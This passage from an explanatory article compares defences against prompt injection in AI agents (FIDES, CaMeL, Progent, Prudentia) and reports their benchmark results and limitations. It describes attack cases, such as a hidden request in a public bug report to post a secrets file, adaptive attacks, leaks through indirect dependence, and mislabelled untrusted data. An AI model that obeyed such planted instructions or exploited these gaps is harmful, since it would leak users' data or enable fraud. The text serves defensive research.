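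FIDES checks two main policies before a tool call. A consequential action, such as a payment, must be based on trusted data, and the agent may send data only if every recipient is allowed to read it. A deployer can apply the policies to parts of a call. For example, the decision to send a message and the choice of recipient might have to be based on trusted data, while the message itself could include text from a web search.

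If an agent reads an untrusted email directly, everything it decides afterwards counts as untrusted, and it loses access to most useful tools. FIDES avoids this by hiding untrusted text in variables, as in Willison's pattern. The planning model can open a variable if it needs to, but the same restrictions then apply.

### What the designs guarantee

The integrity guarantee is that untrusted data can't cause an action that the policy reserves for trusted data, unless someone approves an exception. This holds even if the attacker completely fools the model.

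For confidentiality, Costa and colleagues prove a property called explicit secrecy, which means that if two databases differ only in their secret data, any given sequence of the agent's steps has the same publicly visible effects on both. An attacker may still learn something secret from which steps the agent takes. If the shop's agent emails a supplier only when the bank balance is above £10,000, the email reveals something about the balance without containing the figure. Preventing this would mean banning almost every visible action after the agent had read anything secret, so Costa and colleagues settled for the weaker property.

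CaMeL has similar leaks. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) reports that CaMeL's creators demonstrated two, one using an indirect dependence like the supplier email and the other using errors that an attacker could trigger. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) argues that Python features, including error handling, prevent strong guarantees about information flow, and it recommends a simpler language built for security.

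The guarantees of CaMeL and FIDES depend on several assumptions:

- The user's messages, the system prompt and the tool descriptions contain no hostile instructions.
- The tools work as described, and the attacker can't alter the software that checks the calls.
- Every piece of data has the right label.
- The policies cover every dangerous action.
- Anyone who approves an exception judges it correctly.

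The forged click in Claude for Chrome would break the first assumption, because the request reached the model as the user's own. The guarantees also don't cover the agent's own mistakes. An agent that misunderstands its user can still delete the wrong file, even when it uses only trusted data.

### Results on AgentDojo

Researchers most often test these designs on AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates an office workspace, a travel service, a bank and the messaging service Slack. It has 97 user tasks, such as paying a bill described in a file. Costa and colleagues used 36 attacker goals, planted as instructions in emails, files and other content. They paired each user task with every attacker goal in the same environment, and programs checked whether the agent completed the task and whether the attacker succeeded.

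In tests with GPT-4o, which is now long out of date, Costa and colleagues found 152 successful attacks against an ordinary agent without policy checks and none against FIDES, which includes them. When they turned off FIDES's checks, 21 attacks succeeded because the model could open variables and continue as normal. Adding the checks to the ordinary agent blocked every attack.

AgentDojo's scoring programs counted three successful attacks on FIDES with its checks on. Costa and colleagues inspected these cases and removed them. The cases they removed across all the agents included blocked calls that the benchmark had wrongly counted as successes, messages that the policy allowed, and attacks that changed only text. A score of zero therefore means that no attack broke the policy, but attackers may still have influenced what the agent wrote.

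The checks made the agents much less useful. This table gives the share of tasks completed when nobody attacked:

| Agent | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary agent, with checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES, with checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

Averaged over the four environments, the checks reduced the ordinary agent's completion rate from 84% to 42%, while FIDES completed 50% of tasks. Many of the banking failures were by design, because the task told the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it. Others occurred because GPT-4o mishandled variables, a problem that better models can reduce. With the reasoning model o1, FIDES completed 68% of travel tasks, up from 41% with GPT-4o.

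CaMeL reduced task completion less than FIDES did. Narisetty and colleagues cite a completion rate of 77% with OpenAI's o3, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and no successful attacks of the kind CaMeL is meant to stop. But CaMeL used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens, so a task would cost about 2.8 times as much. The two systems ran on different models, so these results don't show that CaMeL is better than FIDES.

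### Do they resist adaptive attacks?

Most of these results come from static attacks, which Nasr and colleagues showed to be a poor guide for defences that rely on detection. Designs that enforce fixed rules should be harder to break, because an attacker has to both fool the model and find a harmful action that the rules allow. But few researchers have tested this.

Narisetty and colleagues tested Progent, which checks each of an agent's tool calls against a set of permissions. A language model writes those permissions and can widen them as the agent works, so the team wrote an adaptive attack that described the harmful action as routine and already authorised. With an agent running on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, AgentDojo's standard attack succeeded in 25.8% of test cases without Progent and 4.2% with it. The adaptive attack succeeded in 2.6%.

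Progent withstood the only attack it was tested against, which was handwritten and whose milder wording may also have made it less persuasive to the agent. With Progent, the agent completed only 27.1% of legitimate tasks while under attack, down from 45.2%, and needed about 15 times as many model calls per task. The researchers work for LaunchSafe, which is building its own security tools on the same approach, but they say explicitly that the test doesn't prove such defences robust.

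### When the next step depends on the text

AgentDojo may also make these designs look more useful than they are. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) counts only six of AgentDojo's 97 tasks as needing a plan that changes along the way, so a defence can do well by sticking to its first plan. Costa and colleagues use a broader definition, under which more than 40% of the banking and Slack tasks depend on what the agent reads.

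Li and colleagues built a benchmark of 60 tasks in shopping, software projects and daily life. Every task requires the agent to adjust its plan. The tasks take 7.1 steps on average, about twice as many as AgentDojo's, and include helpful instructions from third parties, such as a checkout page's instruction to log in first. CaMeL and DRIFT both lost much of their usefulness on these tasks, even though DRIFT has a validator meant to allow sensible changes to its initial plan. Progent performed poorly because accurate permissions are harder to write when an agent has many tools.

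Li and colleagues conclude that almost no existing defence is ready for real use. They compared defences using GPT-4o, so a newer model would probably write better plans. But CaMeL would still have a problem, because its planner writes the program in advance, and the program can handle a login page only if the planner predicted that one might appear.

FIDES offers a partial solution. Suppose a user asks an agent to read three emails and add a calendar event if any of them requests a meeting:

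1. The agent fetches the emails, and the software hides their text in variables.
2. The quarantined model answers whether there is a meeting request, and the software accepts only yes or no.
3. The planning model sees the answer, which is too short to contain an instruction.
4. If the answer is yes, the quarantined model extracts the date and participants into a new variable.
5. The planning model creates the event without seeing those details.

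An attacker can still put a false meeting in the calendar, but can't make the agent forward the inbox. For this to work, the policy has to let a yes-or-no answer from untrusted text trigger the calendar tool. Costa and colleagues justify this by how little information the answer carries. A choice between m options carries at most log₂ m bits, so a yes-or-no answer carries at most one.

However, limiting how much the text can communicate doesn't limit how much harm the answer can do. If the shop's agent asks whether a parcel arrived broken and pays £80 when the answer is yes, an attacker needs to control only that one bit to get the money. Labels can't show whether the answer is true, which is the difficulty behind Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's argument about context.

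### Counting approvals as well as completed tasks

Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) argue in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* that comparing systems by how many tasks they complete is unfair to designs like FIDES. Real products often ask the user to approve every consequential action, while a system with labels has to ask only about actions that would break a policy. The paper therefore measures TCR@k, the share of tasks that an agent completes with at most k approvals per task. TCR@0 is the share it completes with no approvals.

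They also built Prudentia, a successor to FIDES that tells the planning model about the labels and policies so that it can plan around them. On AgentDojo with o3-mini, the agents completed these shares of tasks without any approvals:

| Agent | Tasks completed without approval |
|---|---|
| Ordinary agent that asks before every consequential action | 24.3% |
| Ordinary agent with labels | 35.5% |
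| FIDES | 50.1% |
| Prudentia | 59.1% |

By this measure, labels let an agent do more on its own. The comparison is right for a company that would otherwise ask its staff to approve every action, but less relevant to one that would let the agent act freely and accept the risk.

Prudentia also blocked every attack in WASP, a browser benchmark, without needing any approvals. Attackers hijacked the ordinary agent in 14.6% to 61.1% of cases, depending on the model and website. But the user's tasks were only to comment on or upvote a post, so the agent never had to read untrusted text to decide what to do.

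Prudentia can also ask the user to endorse a document, after which it treats the contents as trusted. If an email lists ten jobs, the user can endorse it once instead of approving ten actions. But if an attacker has added an eleventh job, the endorsement authorises that too. Endorsement is therefore suitable only for text that the user has read.

### First uses in products

Microsoft added FIDES to Agent Framework, its toolkit for building agents, in May 2026 as an experimental feature. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) describes an agent that sorts bug reports on GitHub. An attacker files a public report with a hidden request to read a file of secrets and post its contents as a comment. The agent may obey and read the file, but FIDES labels the contents private and then blocks the agent from posting a public comment.

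Microsoft and GitHub have also added experimental labels to GitHub Copilot CLI, a coding agent, though the labels don't yet cover every tool. GitHub's connector labels content from public repositories as public and untrusted, and content from private ones as private and trusted, so developers don't have to label each file. But if an employee copies a stranger's bug report into a private repository, any instruction hidden in it will also be labelled trusted.

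### Mistakes in labels and policies

Agent Framework treats data from an unlabelled tool as trusted and public. If the shop forgot to label its inbox tool, a hostile email would count as the shop's own data and pass the integrity checks. Microsoft is considering treating unlabelled data as untrusted instead. That would be safer but cause more interruptions, because once untrusted text enters the agent's context, the rest of the run normally counts as untrusted.

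Policies can be wrong too. Suppose the shop lets its agent email anyone in its contacts, but its mail software automatically adds everyone who writes in. An attacker could become a trusted recipient by sending one email, even if the system enforced the policy perfectly. *AutoDojo* (2026) notes that such designs need a clear specification of what the agent is meant to do, though they don't need to recognise an injection. Debenedetti and colleagues list the work of writing and maintaining policies among CaMeL's main limitations. The shop should test its policies with planted emails, as it would test a filter.

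### False facts that break no rule

These designs wouldn't reliably have protected the customer whom the shop's second bot sent to a fraudulent returns page, because the false directions could still have reached her in a summary without any forbidden tool call. Narisetty and colleagues note that CaMeL explicitly doesn't try to prevent this kind of harm.

Costa and colleagues describe an email that gets the quarantined model to write an empty summary. They suggest also requiring a message's contents to be trusted, but then the agent could never send anyone a summary of outside email. A narrower rule is often enough. The shop could let its bot summarise complaints but have it take return addresses, prices and bank details only from the shop's own records.

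### Users who approve every exception

Kolluri and colleagues count zero successful attacks on AgentDojo, partly because they assume a person would stop any harmful action the system flagged. If users approved dangerous actions as often as the testers in Anthropic's experiment did, about 86% of the attacks that reached an approval prompt would succeed.

Labels may make people more careful by reducing the number of approval prompts. They also let the software show where a value came from. In Bob's case, the prompt could warn that the address appears only in a file that outsiders can edit. Kolluri and colleagues leave the design of such prompts to future work, and nobody has shown that prompts like these would make users refuse more attacks. For actions that the shop would never want, such as sending its customer list to a new address, the policy should block the call without offering an approval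 button.
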